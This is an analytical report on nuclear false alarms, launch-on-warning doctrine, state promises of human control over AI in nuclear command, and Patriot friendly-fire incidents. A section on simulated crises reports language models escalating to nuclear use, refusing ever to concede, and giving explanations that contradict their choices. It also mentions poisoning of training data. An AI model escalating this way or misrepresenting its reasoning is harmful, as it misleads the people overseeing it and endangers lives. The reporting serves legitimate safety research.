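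The crew checked the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong. They also looked at the picture from the satellite's sensors and saw no sign of the launches. Petrov reported to the early-warning army that the alarm was false.

Petrov later gave several reasons for this judgement. A surprise attack seemed unlikely, even though relations with the United States were very tense. Officers knew that false alarms happened, and this system was too new to be trusted much. The alarm also showed too few missiles. Petrov's superiors had repeatedly described an American attack as one massive strike, and Forden quotes Petrov as saying that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles".

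The satellite picture, which showed no launches, was Petrov's only direct evidence that the alarm was false. His other reasons came from his beliefs about the United States and the machine. The equipment check had found no fault to explain the alarm, which suggested the alarm was real.

Forden writes that Petrov refused to pass the alert to higher command. But Podvig, drawing on later research into how the chain worked, writes that the alarm went to the early-warning army automatically and appears to have reached the General Staff. Petrov's assessment followed it up the same chain. Petrov could not launch missiles or hold back the warning, so his contribution was to tell his superiors not to believe it. Podvig thinks they would probably have recognised the alarm as false anyway.

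A military commission later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult light. The satellites were aimed at the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against black space and reflections from clouds would be weaker. That night, according to Forden, the sun, the satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected as much sunlight as possible towards the sensor.

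### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, on Norway's northern coast, to study the upper atmosphere. It flew towards the North Pole and reached an altitude of about 1,500 kilometres. A Russian radar near Olenegorsk, on the Kola peninsula, detected the rocket, and by all indications the early-warning system generated an alarm.

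Unlike the other alarms, this one involved a real rocket, much larger than any that had flown from the site before. Forden writes that its path looked to the radar technicians like that of an American submarine-launched missile meant to explode high in the atmosphere and blind Russian radars. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the technicians.

The next day, President Boris Yeltsin said he had conferred with military chiefs during the incident using his Cheget, the portable terminal that connects Russian leaders for decisions about nuclear weapons. Forden accepts this and describes Russia as "poised, for a few moments at least," to launch a full-scale attack. Podvig thinks Yeltsin's statement was untrue. No knowledgeable, independent source has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated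 the Cheget to Yeltsin the day after.

Podvig's case is stronger, although the evidence for the demonstration comes from private correspondence and no official record has settled the matter. Even if Yeltsin did use the terminal, the leaders could only have used it at that stage to send a preliminary command, which lets a later launch order reach the forces, and no account suggests that they did.

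It is also unclear who decided the rocket was harmless. Forden reasons that Russia's satellites, which were monitoring the American missile fields, must have shown no launches there. That would have been good evidence against a large attack, but nobody has documented an officer using it to dismiss the alarm.

The table sets out the main episodes in order of date.

| Date | What the machine reported | Why people doubted it | How long it took | What it set in motion |
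|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s, USSR | An order to go on combat alert | Unknown | Unknown | One of about 30 command centres went on alert |
| 13 January 1978, USSR | A missile attack from China | Unknown | Called off 7 minutes before predicted impact | No retaliatory procedure |
| 9 November 1979, US | A massive Soviet attack | Sensors showed no launches | 6 or 8 minutes | Ten fighters and the president's command aircraft took off |
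| 3 June 1980, US | 2 to 2,020 missiles | No launches on sensors, erratic numbers, conflicting displays | Doubted within minutes; alert lasted 33 | Bomber crews started engines; Pacific command aircraft took off |
| 6 June 1980, US | 6 to 2,020 missiles | No launches on sensors; known fault | 3.5 minutes; alert lasted 17 | Bomber crews started engines |
| 26 September 1983, USSR | Several American missiles | No launches in the satellite picture, too few missiles, new system | Unknown | Alarm went up the chain of command |
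| 25 January 1995, Russia | A missile rising from the direction of Norway | Unknown | Unknown | Alarm reached Moscow; use of Yeltsin's terminal disputed |

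## Did human judgement prevent nuclear war?

In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov refused to believe a computer's alarm. In *Did Stanislav Petrov Save the World in 1983?*, an article for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, Podvig says he thinks this was a brave and correct call, but that it probably didn't avert a war. The popular account that Petrov saved the world assumes that Soviet leaders would have believed the alarm if he had confirmed it, and that they would then have launched missiles because of it. Podvig doubts both assumptions.

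### What Soviet leaders would have done

According to Podvig, a Soviet government commission considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it, although in the popular account it was Soviet policy. Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles on a warning of attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. The commission instead recommended making sure that enough missiles would survive an attack to retaliate afterwards. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most of the Soviet ones in their silos. Soviet radars would have detected incoming missiles too late for leaders to decide anything, and satellites could confirm an attack without adding useful time. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, and these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

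A Soviet launch therefore took several steps:

1. The General Staff checked the alarm and set up a conference call, probably with the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
2. If they agreed, they sent a preliminary command. Until then, the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order.
3. The General Staff waited for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
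4. The leaders could then order a launch or decide against it, for example if a single explosion looked like an accident.

Handwritten notes by Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission since the 1960s, support this. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019) published his statement that leaders could order retaliation "only after first nuclear explosions" on the country's territory. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to launch missiles while an attack was still under way, and hardened some of them to fly through a mushroom cloud, but even this option required explosions first. If Khromov is right, Petrov's alarm could not have directly produced anything worse than a preliminary command.

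Other witnesses disagree. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, interviewed Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, who said the real Soviet posture was to strike first in a crisis, because knowledgeable leaders did not trust their forces to survive an attack and respond. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, report that Soviet defence leaders came to emphasise launch on warning more. Translation may explain part of this conflict. Khromov pointed out that a Russian term often translated as "launch on warning" means launching after the first warheads have landed. Surikov's claim is harder to explain away, but it concerns a strike prompted by signs that the enemy was preparing for war, and Petrov's alarm was not such a sign.

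In 2022 Podvig called it certain that the higher command centres would have recognised the alarm as false without Petrov, but in 2025 he called it only likely. The weaker claim fits the evidence better. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and the false attacks of January 1978 and March 1979 did not start the launch procedure. Marshal Akhromeev, a senior General Staff officer in 1983, told Hines and colleagues that war had not seemed imminent that year. But as Podvig concedes, nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had kept silent or confirmed the attack. Petrov did not know either, and he deserves credit for the decision even if others would have caught the mistake.

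### The American option to launch early

American policy left more room for a catastrophic mistake. In the late 1970s, according to the National Security Archive (2019), the Carter administration added an option called "launch under attack" to the nuclear war plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave it the same definition as launch on warning, which was firing after an attack was detected but before the first warhead arrived. Defense Secretary Harold Brown supported it as a deterrent because Soviet planners could no longer count on destroying American missiles in their silos.

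William Odom, who took the night-time calls about false alarms, wanted the United States to give up the option of launching on warning. In the autumn of 1979 he wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that American missiles were under attack, and that a quick launch would hit empty Soviet silos. The United States kept the option. President Reagan ruled out relying irrevocably on launch on warning in a directive, but he wanted Soviet planners to remain uncertain about what the United States would do. George W. Bush, as a candidate, and Barack Obama criticised the quick-launch posture, but neither changed it as president.

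Some analysts estimate that a president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide, while defenders of the option to launch on warning reply that a president can always wait for better information (Congressional Research Service, 2024). A president can wait, but one who believes the warning also believes that the country will lose its land-based missiles by waiting. If Brzezinski really came within a minute of waking Carter over a false report of 2,200 missiles, that was probably more dangerous than Petrov's alarm, because the American war plan contained an option to launch on such a warning.

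Russia may have moved closer to the American position since then. Its published doctrine of 2020 allows for nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, and the 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant to keep opponents uncertain, because Russia's geography still gives its leaders too little time to act on a warning. In *Stabilizing Decisions*, Dvorkin (2015) treated launch on warning as a real option for both countries and urged their presidents to abandon it together.

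### Perimeter and the automatic trigger

A country that waits for nuclear explosions before retaliating risks losing its leaders in the first ones. The Soviet Union dealt with this partly through Perimeter, a system of rockets that could transmit launch orders directly to missile silos if other communications failed. A reserve command post could order a launch if the leaders had already sent a preliminary command, sensors had confirmed nuclear explosions, and the post had lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's command centre.

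Many descriptions add that a computer would have made this last decision. RAND, for example, describes a "Dead Hand" that allows a launch without oversight by national leaders. Soviet engineers did design an automatic trigger. Surikov, who led the work, said it used seismic, light and radiation sensors and that two senior officials approved it. Akhromeev then rejected it on General Korobushin's advice, and it "was never realized". General Danilevich said the Soviets had stopped developing such systems because they were too dangerous and unreliable. However, Burr and Savranskaya write that several interviewees said the trigger had been deployed but would be switched on only in a crisis. Months before Surikov's interview, Korobushin himself had told Hines that the trigger existed.

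A document from 1985 supports those who say the automatic version was not used. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party department for military industry, complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) quotes the complaint and concludes that the Soviet Union never built the system. An official in Belyakov's position is unlikely to have lobbied for something that already existed. The document cannot show what happened after 1985, but together with Surikov's and Danilevich's accounts, it makes it unlikely that the automatic version existed.

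The human in Perimeter might have been poorly placed to judge. According to Gizmodo, with the normal chain of command gone, the decision would have fallen to whoever was on duty in the bunker, possibly a 25-year-old junior officer. The system was more useful before any attack. Gizmodo reports that its purpose was to calm hotheads in the Soviet military by assuring them that they could still strike back. Leaders who trusted that assurance had less reason to launch on an uncertain alarm.

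### How likely an alarm is to be real

Suppose a real attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year, and the warning system would certainly detect it. NORAD told Senate investigators that its equipment transmitted false data two or three times a year, so suppose there are two serious false alarms a year. Officers should then expect about one real alarm for every 2,000 false ones.

If *a* is the expected number of real attacks in a period and *f* the expected number of false alarms, the share of alarms that are real is *a* / (*a* + *f*). The table shows this share for a month of crisis in which the chance of attack is 1%, and for a warning system that gives a false alarm only once a century.

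| | Two false alarms a year | One false alarm a century |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 1 in 2,001 is real | 1 in 11 is real |
| Month of crisis | about 1 in 18 is real | 12 in 13 are real |

In a crisis, the same signal from the same machine is far more likely to be real. Petrov doubted the warning he received partly because a surprise attack seemed absurd, and people who receive a warning during a crisis have less reason to think so. The figures may make the crisis month look better than it is, because they assume that false alarms are no more frequent when both sides are moving more forces. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) modelled the risk of a mistaken launch more fully, using fault trees, which map the combinations of failures that could lead to one.

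The right-hand column shows how a more reliable system can make each false alarm more dangerous. Officers should believe an alarm from this system during a crisis, but 1 in 13 of those alarms will be false. The total risk depends on how often false alarms occur and how likely leaders are to act on them. In this example, false alarms become 200 times rarer, so the better system is still safer unless leaders become more than 200 times as likely to launch in response to one.

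Podvig has argued that improving early warning could do more harm than good in Russia. CISAC's *If It's Broke, Don't Fix It* warns that repairing Russia's early-warning system would increase the danger of an accidental launch, because the system had at best a marginal role in decisions. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) notes that false alarms are more common early in a system's life, and worries about China building a new system while putting its missiles on alert. Petrov's system was also new, but he knew not to trust it.

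### What gave officers room to doubt

Officers also had evidence about each particular alarm. The odds that an alarm is real, after someone sees a piece of evidence, are

odds before × (chance of that evidence in a real attack / chance of it in a false alarm).

Petrov remarked that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. If 1% of real attacks would begin with so few, but half of false alarms look like that, the odds of a real attack fall by a factor of 50, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 100,000. In November 1979 the same reasoning made the alarm look more real, because the officers expected a massive attack and the warning showed one. But the sensors detected nothing, which would have been almost impossible in a real attack of that size.

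These factors can be multiplied only if the pieces of evidence are independent. In June 1980, having several command centres gave less protection than it seemed to, because one faulty chip was sending false numbers to three of them. The officers were lucky that it sent each centre different numbers. If all three displays had shown the same 200 missiles, comparing them by telephone would have made the attack seem more real.

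Officers also had time to correct mistakes before they became irreversible. Bomber crews could start their engines and shut them down again, and a Soviet preliminary command did not launch any missiles. American officials had seen the importance of this by 1960, when a government study noted that bombers, unlike missiles, could be recalled, and questioned launching missiles on a warning alone. Slow decision-making helped too. Akhromeev told Hines and colleagues that a Soviet decision to strike first would have taken so long that only a response would have been possible.

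### Good organisation or good luck?

The political scientist Scott Sagan searched formerly classified archives for close calls with American nuclear weapons and came to distrust the reassuring safety record. *Limits of safety* summarises his argument in three parts. Nuclear organisations are so complex that adding backup devices often creates hidden faults that disable several safeguards at once. Their parts are tightly coupled, so one failure quickly leads to others. And the people in them have their own interests to protect, which limits what they learn from accidents. Sagan built on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that such systems will eventually have "normal accidents", whatever their operators do.

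Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" are more hopeful. They argue that some organisations run dangerous technology with very few accidents because of how they work. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists practices such as constant training, learning from near misses and rehearsing imagined failures.

The events of 1979 and 1980 fit Sagan's argument well. NORAD's test messages, meant to check the lines, carried a false warning of attack, and the conference that was supposed to end the alarm led to an aircraft taking off. Brown's assurance that the November error could not recur was proved wrong in less than four months. Before June 1980, NORAD did not keep a record of false data from its equipment.

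But organisations did learn some things. Both NORAD and SAC made changes after the alarms of June 1980. Podvig's history of Soviet weapons accidents contains a better example for the optimists. Two missiles exploded in their silos in 1967, early in their deployment. According to an official account, there were no more such explosions, and Podvig thinks this was probably because of better procedures for handling armed missiles. Soviet crews also brought thousands of smaller nuclear weapons home as their country collapsed, apparently without an accident.

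Crews load missiles and move warheads routinely, so they can learn from repetition which procedures work. A convincing false warning of attack in the middle of a crisis is rare and different each time, so high-reliability methods probably help less with it. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) doubt more generally that these methods are much use for complex, high-risk systems.

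### Seven alarms and no war

Both sides can cite the same incident, because a false alarm caught in time can be seen as a success for the organisation or as a failure that happened to end well. The previous section's table lists only seven episodes. If each had carried a 10% chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all seven would have been 48%. The true risk was probably much lower in most of them, but the evidence for that comes from knowledge of the procedures. The fact that all seven ended without nuclear war adds little, particularly because few people would be left to compile the list if one of them had led to it.

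The record also cannot show how well officers would have recognised a real attack, because none occurred. An officer who dismissed every alarm without checking it would have done just as well.

It is also unclear whether judgement was essential each time. A simple rule that there is no attack unless sensors detect missiles would have dismissed the American alarms of 1979 and 1980. The best case for human judgement may be the least famous one, the false order of the mid-1970s. All but one of about thirty Soviet command centres ignored it, although their procedures told them to follow it. A machine built to follow those procedures would have obeyed. But people also caused some of the alarms. In one case, a commander ran a training attack on a working computer to impress a visitor.

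### What carries over to AI

In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". The American officers gave a lot of weight to a display of random numbers even though they could see sensor data that showed no attack. Podvig asks what they would have done with a polished assessment from an AI system. Calling NORAD might not have helped if nobody there knew how the system had reached its conclusion. The checklists also had no option for distrusting the machine, and the officers apparently did not feel free to invent one.

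The useful conditions are those a designer can copy. People who supervise an AI system need a source of information independent of it, a first step they can reverse, permission to disbelieve the system without first explaining its fault, and a way to wait without much harm. Such a delay is often easier to arrange than it was for missiles, as Railway showed when it delayed deletions by 48 hours.

The officers could start by doubting an alarm because an attack on any given night was so unlikely. This was their strongest protection, and it is harder to copy when reviewing an AI agent's actions. In the earlier example, 980 of the agent's 1,000 proposed deletions are correct, so a reviewer who reasons the same way would start by trusting each proposal.

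## What have nuclear states promised about AI, and what do the promises leave open?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control over nuclear weapons as AI spreads through their armed forces. *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, from the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, collects their statements and lists none from Israel or North Korea. The wording of the statements differs, and it determines how much of the work each government could hand to a machine without breaking its promise.

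### What each promise covers

Most of the promises cover only part of the process of using nuclear weapons. Someone has to assess the warning and prepare the options before a leader decides whether to use the weapons, and others have to carry out any order that follows.

The United States, Britain and France made one of the broadest promises in August 2022, in a paper for a conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They pledged to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to work done before a decision. However, nuclear states have not agreed on which actions are "critical".

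In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This agreement between rivals was useful, but it covers only the decision itself. Congress addressed how the decision is carried out in section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025, which declared that AI must not weaken the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". A president who acted on a machine's false warning would not breach that principle, as long as people carried out the order.

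The American report to the treaty's 2026 review conference returned to the broader promise to keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions". Read literally, this is looser than the 2022 paper, which requires human involvement in every critical action, although the Arms Control Association treats the two as the same policy. One officer reading an AI's assessment aloud to the president might be enough to meet the 2026 wording.

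Russia's report to the same conference says, in an unofficial translation, that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons". That could mean humans are involved in every step or only the last. China's white paper of November 2025 says that people must take "the ultimate responsibility" and that weapons must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". But a leader can take full responsibility for a launch after relying entirely on a machine, and preventing unauthorised actions would not stop a leader from ordering a launch because of a false alarm.

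Governments can also drop these promises. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, notes that the first draft of a US-led declaration on military AI, from 2023, included the 2022 wording, but the current version does not.

### The UN resolution

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command systems. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. These systems handle warning and planning as well as launch orders, so the demand goes further than most national promises. The resolution also urges nuclear states to publish policies confirming that AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to explain how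 they carry them out. It is not legally binding and creates no body to check compliance.

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists six nuclear-armed states among the opponents: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. Yet the resolution's preamble cites the statement by Biden and Xi and the French and British policy as examples for others to follow.

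*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that France, Britain and the United States said the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command. Their objection had some merit, since the one paragraph on benefits is mostly about verifying disarmament. The paper also reports that Japan abstained over the balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but said the text could have better shown how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war (United Nations, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025).

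Still, a missing paragraph on benefits is a weak reason to vote against a demand that a government says it already meets. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear states wanted to avoid creating even non-binding expectations about their conduct. American policy on military AI had also changed, and in the same session the United States opposed a broader resolution similar to one it had supported a year earlier. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States warned the broader text could lead to "a global governance regime".

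Russia's objection was more substantial. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate called the resolution premature because states have no shared definition of AI or of human control, and said that nuclear states should discuss the matter first. The terms are indeed vague, as the national promises show. But Russia had opposed using "meaningful human control" and similar phrases in international agreements. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear states are also holding no talks on how to put the principle into practice.

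The resolution also put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's 2026 session. It is unclear whether that session adopted anything further. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed outcome, as the previous two had.

### One warning, from sensor to leader

A nuclear missile can take 8 to 35 minutes to arrive, according to *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019). Suppose that, during a crisis, a satellite detects heat over an ocean, and a missile launched from there would reach the capital in twelve minutes.

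1. In the first minute, an AI program sorts the satellite's signals. It discards most of them as reflections and keeps three as possible launches.
2. By the third minute, another program has combined these with radar data and intelligence reports and puts the probability of an attack at 94%. An officer has a minute to review this figure and passes it on.
3. By the fifth minute, a third program has drafted three responses and predicted the results of each. All three are nuclear strikes. Waiting for more evidence is not on the list.
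4. In the seventh minute, the leader chooses one.
5. Officers check that the order is genuine and launch the missiles.

The table shows where each promise would require a person, on a literal reading.

| | Assessing the warning | Drafting the options | Deciding | Carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, British and French paper, 2022 | If "critical" | If "critical" | Implied | If "critical" |
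| Biden and Xi, 2024 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Section 1638 | No | No | Implied | Yes |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| American report, 2026 | At least one person in these two steps | At least one person in these two steps | Implied | Yes |
| Russian report, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Resolution 80/23, not binding | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An officer approved the warning, a leader made the decision and officers launched the missiles, so a government could claim to have kept any of these promises. Critics would have strong grounds to object only under the 2022 paper and the resolution, and they would have to argue over the meaning of "critical" and "oversight". Yet if the three signals were reflections, nobody in the chain could have found out, because even the leader, who had full authority, saw only a number and a list.

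This problem is older than AI. Sankaran quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who wrote that the American warning system leaves the decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors". AI could make it worse by combining all the evidence into one estimate. In June 1980, officers could compare a false display with separate sensor displays in the same room. The officer in the example would need a similar way to check the AI's estimate, and enough time to use it.

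The estimate would also be hard to trust. Mennesson and Harjani point out that there is little real data for training such systems or measuring their accuracy, and that an enemy could corrupt the training data without anyone noticing until a crisis.

How far this has gone is secret. Kimball quotes the commander of US nuclear forces, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission and help it interpret large amounts of data. The statement could refer to routine analysis and does not establish that AI assesses warnings of attack.

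Kimball proposes firmer limits. One would keep AI programs used in early warning physically disconnected from the authority to launch. This would stop a machine from launching missiles by itself, but would not have helped in the example, where people passed the mistaken estimate from one step to the next. Another would ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, even during a war. That would have removed the list of strikes, but neither limit would have given the leader independent evidence or the option to wait.

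### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how AI models behave in nuclear crises by having them play national leaders. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 games between three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 329 turns. One side had better technology, while the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader inclined to take risks.

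On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time, from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. A random accident occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell it was an accident.

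The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened all-out nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers only three cases, and accidents caused two of them. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, but the accident rule changed both to all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike.

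No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all choices.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline. If the deadline was responsible, a government that tested this model only without one might have concluded that it would be a cautious adviser during a real warning of nuclear attack, which always comes with a deadline.

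The models' explanations would not have helped a human reviewer much. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and, on the same turn, threatened an all-out nuclear attack. GPT-5.2 described an expanded nuclear campaign as "strictly limited to military targets".

The table is not a reliable forecast of what AI would do in a real crisis. The games had winners and losers, which may have led the models to keep fighting, and no real lives were at stake. No people played the same games, so the high rate of nuclear use could come from the rules as much as from the models. There were only 21 games, so a few different outcomes would noticeably change the percentages. Newer models may also behave differently.

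Researchers have compared models with humans in a simpler exercise. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices also depended heavily on how the researchers described the scenario. In another 2024 study, by Rivera and colleagues, several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts.

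None of these experiments tested the arrangement that the promises allow, in which a model advises and a person decides. Researchers could test it by giving experienced officials the same simulated warning with advice from an AI, advice from human staff or no advice. They could make the warning false in some of the games and measure how often the officials launched on a false alarm. They could also check whether the AI's list of options left out waiting or making concessions, as it might, given that the models in Payne's games refused to concede.

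### An AI that argues for waiting

Sankaran argues for a different kind of adviser, an AI that looks for evidence that an alarm is false. The American warning system already processes data quickly, so more speed would add little. Leaders under pressure need someone to argue against the alarm, as Petrov did in 1983, but they cannot count on such a person being on duty.

The benefit could be large. In the previous section's example of a month of crisis, about 1 alarm in 18 was real. Suppose an AI flags 90% of false alarms as doubtful, but also 5% of real ones. A flagged alarm would then have about a 1 in 300 chance of being real. That is a strong reason to wait, particularly for a country whose forces could still retaliate after an attack.

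When the AI does not object, however, the chance that the alarm is real rises to 36%. Nearly two thirds of those alarms would still be false, but leaders would find them more convincing because the AI had checked them. Since the AI would fail to object to only a tenth of false alarms, it would still reduce the risk of a mistaken launch, unless it made leaders more than ten times as likely to launch on those alarms.

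These figures hold only if the AI works, which would be hard to establish. Sankaran suggests training it on past false alarms, but there have been few serious ones and no real nuclear missile attack to compare them with, so developers would have to simulate the attacks. The false alarm of November 1979 came from simulation data, so an AI trained on simulations might have classified it as a real attack. The officers checked the sensors, which requires no AI.

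AI might help more when the sensors are wrong. A program that tracked the positions of the sun, the satellite and the missile fields could have warned Petrov's crew that sunlight on clouds was likely to cause false signals that night. Such a program would be easier to test than one that estimates the chance of war, because sunlight falls on clouds every day.

Better information does not always lead to restraint, though. During a NATO nuclear exercise in 1983, some Soviet forces went to an unusual level of alert. The American general Leonard Perroots advised against raising US readiness in response. A presidential advisory board later called this "a fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision", because he had not known how tense the political situation was. Sankaran counts it as a case of human instinct preventing a disaster. An AI that had set out the evidence of Soviet preparations more fully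 might have persuaded Perroots to recommend raising US readiness.

Any time that AI saves would help only if leaders used it to think, and none of the promises requires them to. If an AI cut the analysis of a warning from five minutes to one, a leader could have four more minutes to look for other evidence or call the other side. A military could instead use those minutes to launch sooner, before incoming missiles destroyed its own.

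## How much control do people have over weapons that act in seconds?

A crew whose radar shows a missile coming at them may have ten seconds to think, compared with the ten minutes a president may have after a nuclear warning. The main argument for letting a weapon fire by itself is that if an attack arrives faster than a person can judge it, a weapon that waits for approval will either fire too late or fire on approval given without judgement.

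The argument for automation is strong for some attacks. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years and became a critic of how the Army used its automation. He still accepts in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm human operators. But a weapon designed for such a salvo may be used mostly for other tasks during a war, as Patriot was in Iraq in 2003.

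### Two friendly aircraft

Patriot's radar tracks objects in the sky, its computer classifies them, and a crew in a van sees the results as symbols on a screen. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it (a human in the loop). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (a human on the loop). Patriot's contractor adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where far fewer objects could be mistaken for a target.

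During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile units engaged 11 targets. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so. In the other two engagements, the units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. According to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, the jet had just begun its descent when Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The computer's criteria were broad enough to fit a descending jet because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile found worldwide.

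The crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. The Patriot battery sent the coded radio query that asks an aircraft to identify itself as a friend but got no answer, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power without warning its crew. The battery did not have the codes for a second, simpler query. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider airspace. They fired, as the rules on self-defence allowed.

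The crew could have waited, and the inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The inquiry found that the crew had about a minute, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) says they had less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different starting points. Even with a minute, the crew would have had to risk their lives on the computer being wrong, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

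After this, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone made it ready. Early in April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. By Hawley's account, the officer directing the batteries gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker then searched for a missile and detected the F/A-18.

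Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* gives a different version, from a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report, in which the operator approved Patriot's recommendation "without independent scrutiny". The accounts differ on whether anyone knowingly approved the shot. If someone did, their approval failed to protect the pilot, just as the standby rule had.

### Why the crews trusted the computer

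The general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The researchers found that the problem had begun many years earlier. Patriot's designers had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without checking whether they could do it. Tests had shown that the computer misclassified some objects, but software upgrades did not fully correct this and training did not cover it.

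Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 made the Army more confident. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question". Their training consisted largely of what an Army inquiry called "rote drills", so a crew could look ready for combat because it was good at the routine. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. This led to automation bias, but in Hawley's view the crews had done what the Army taught them.

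Hawley had warned about much of this in an unpublished 1992 paper, so the account is not just hindsight. Still, two incidents are too few to tell which of these causes mattered most. When the Army later tested new software meant to correct the problems, friendly-fire incidents like those in Iraq were "still all-too-frequent". The test crews' training had also gone badly, so the fault could have been in the software, the crews or both.

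### Forty-one thousand friendly flights

The Defense Science Board noted that coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights in an area with about 60 Patriot units, so the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, with a chance of error each time. Even with only one million observations, two mistaken shootdowns would be an error rate of 0.0002%. But 18% of the American engagements were errors, because there were so few real targets. The 18% is more relevant to a person deciding whether to fire.

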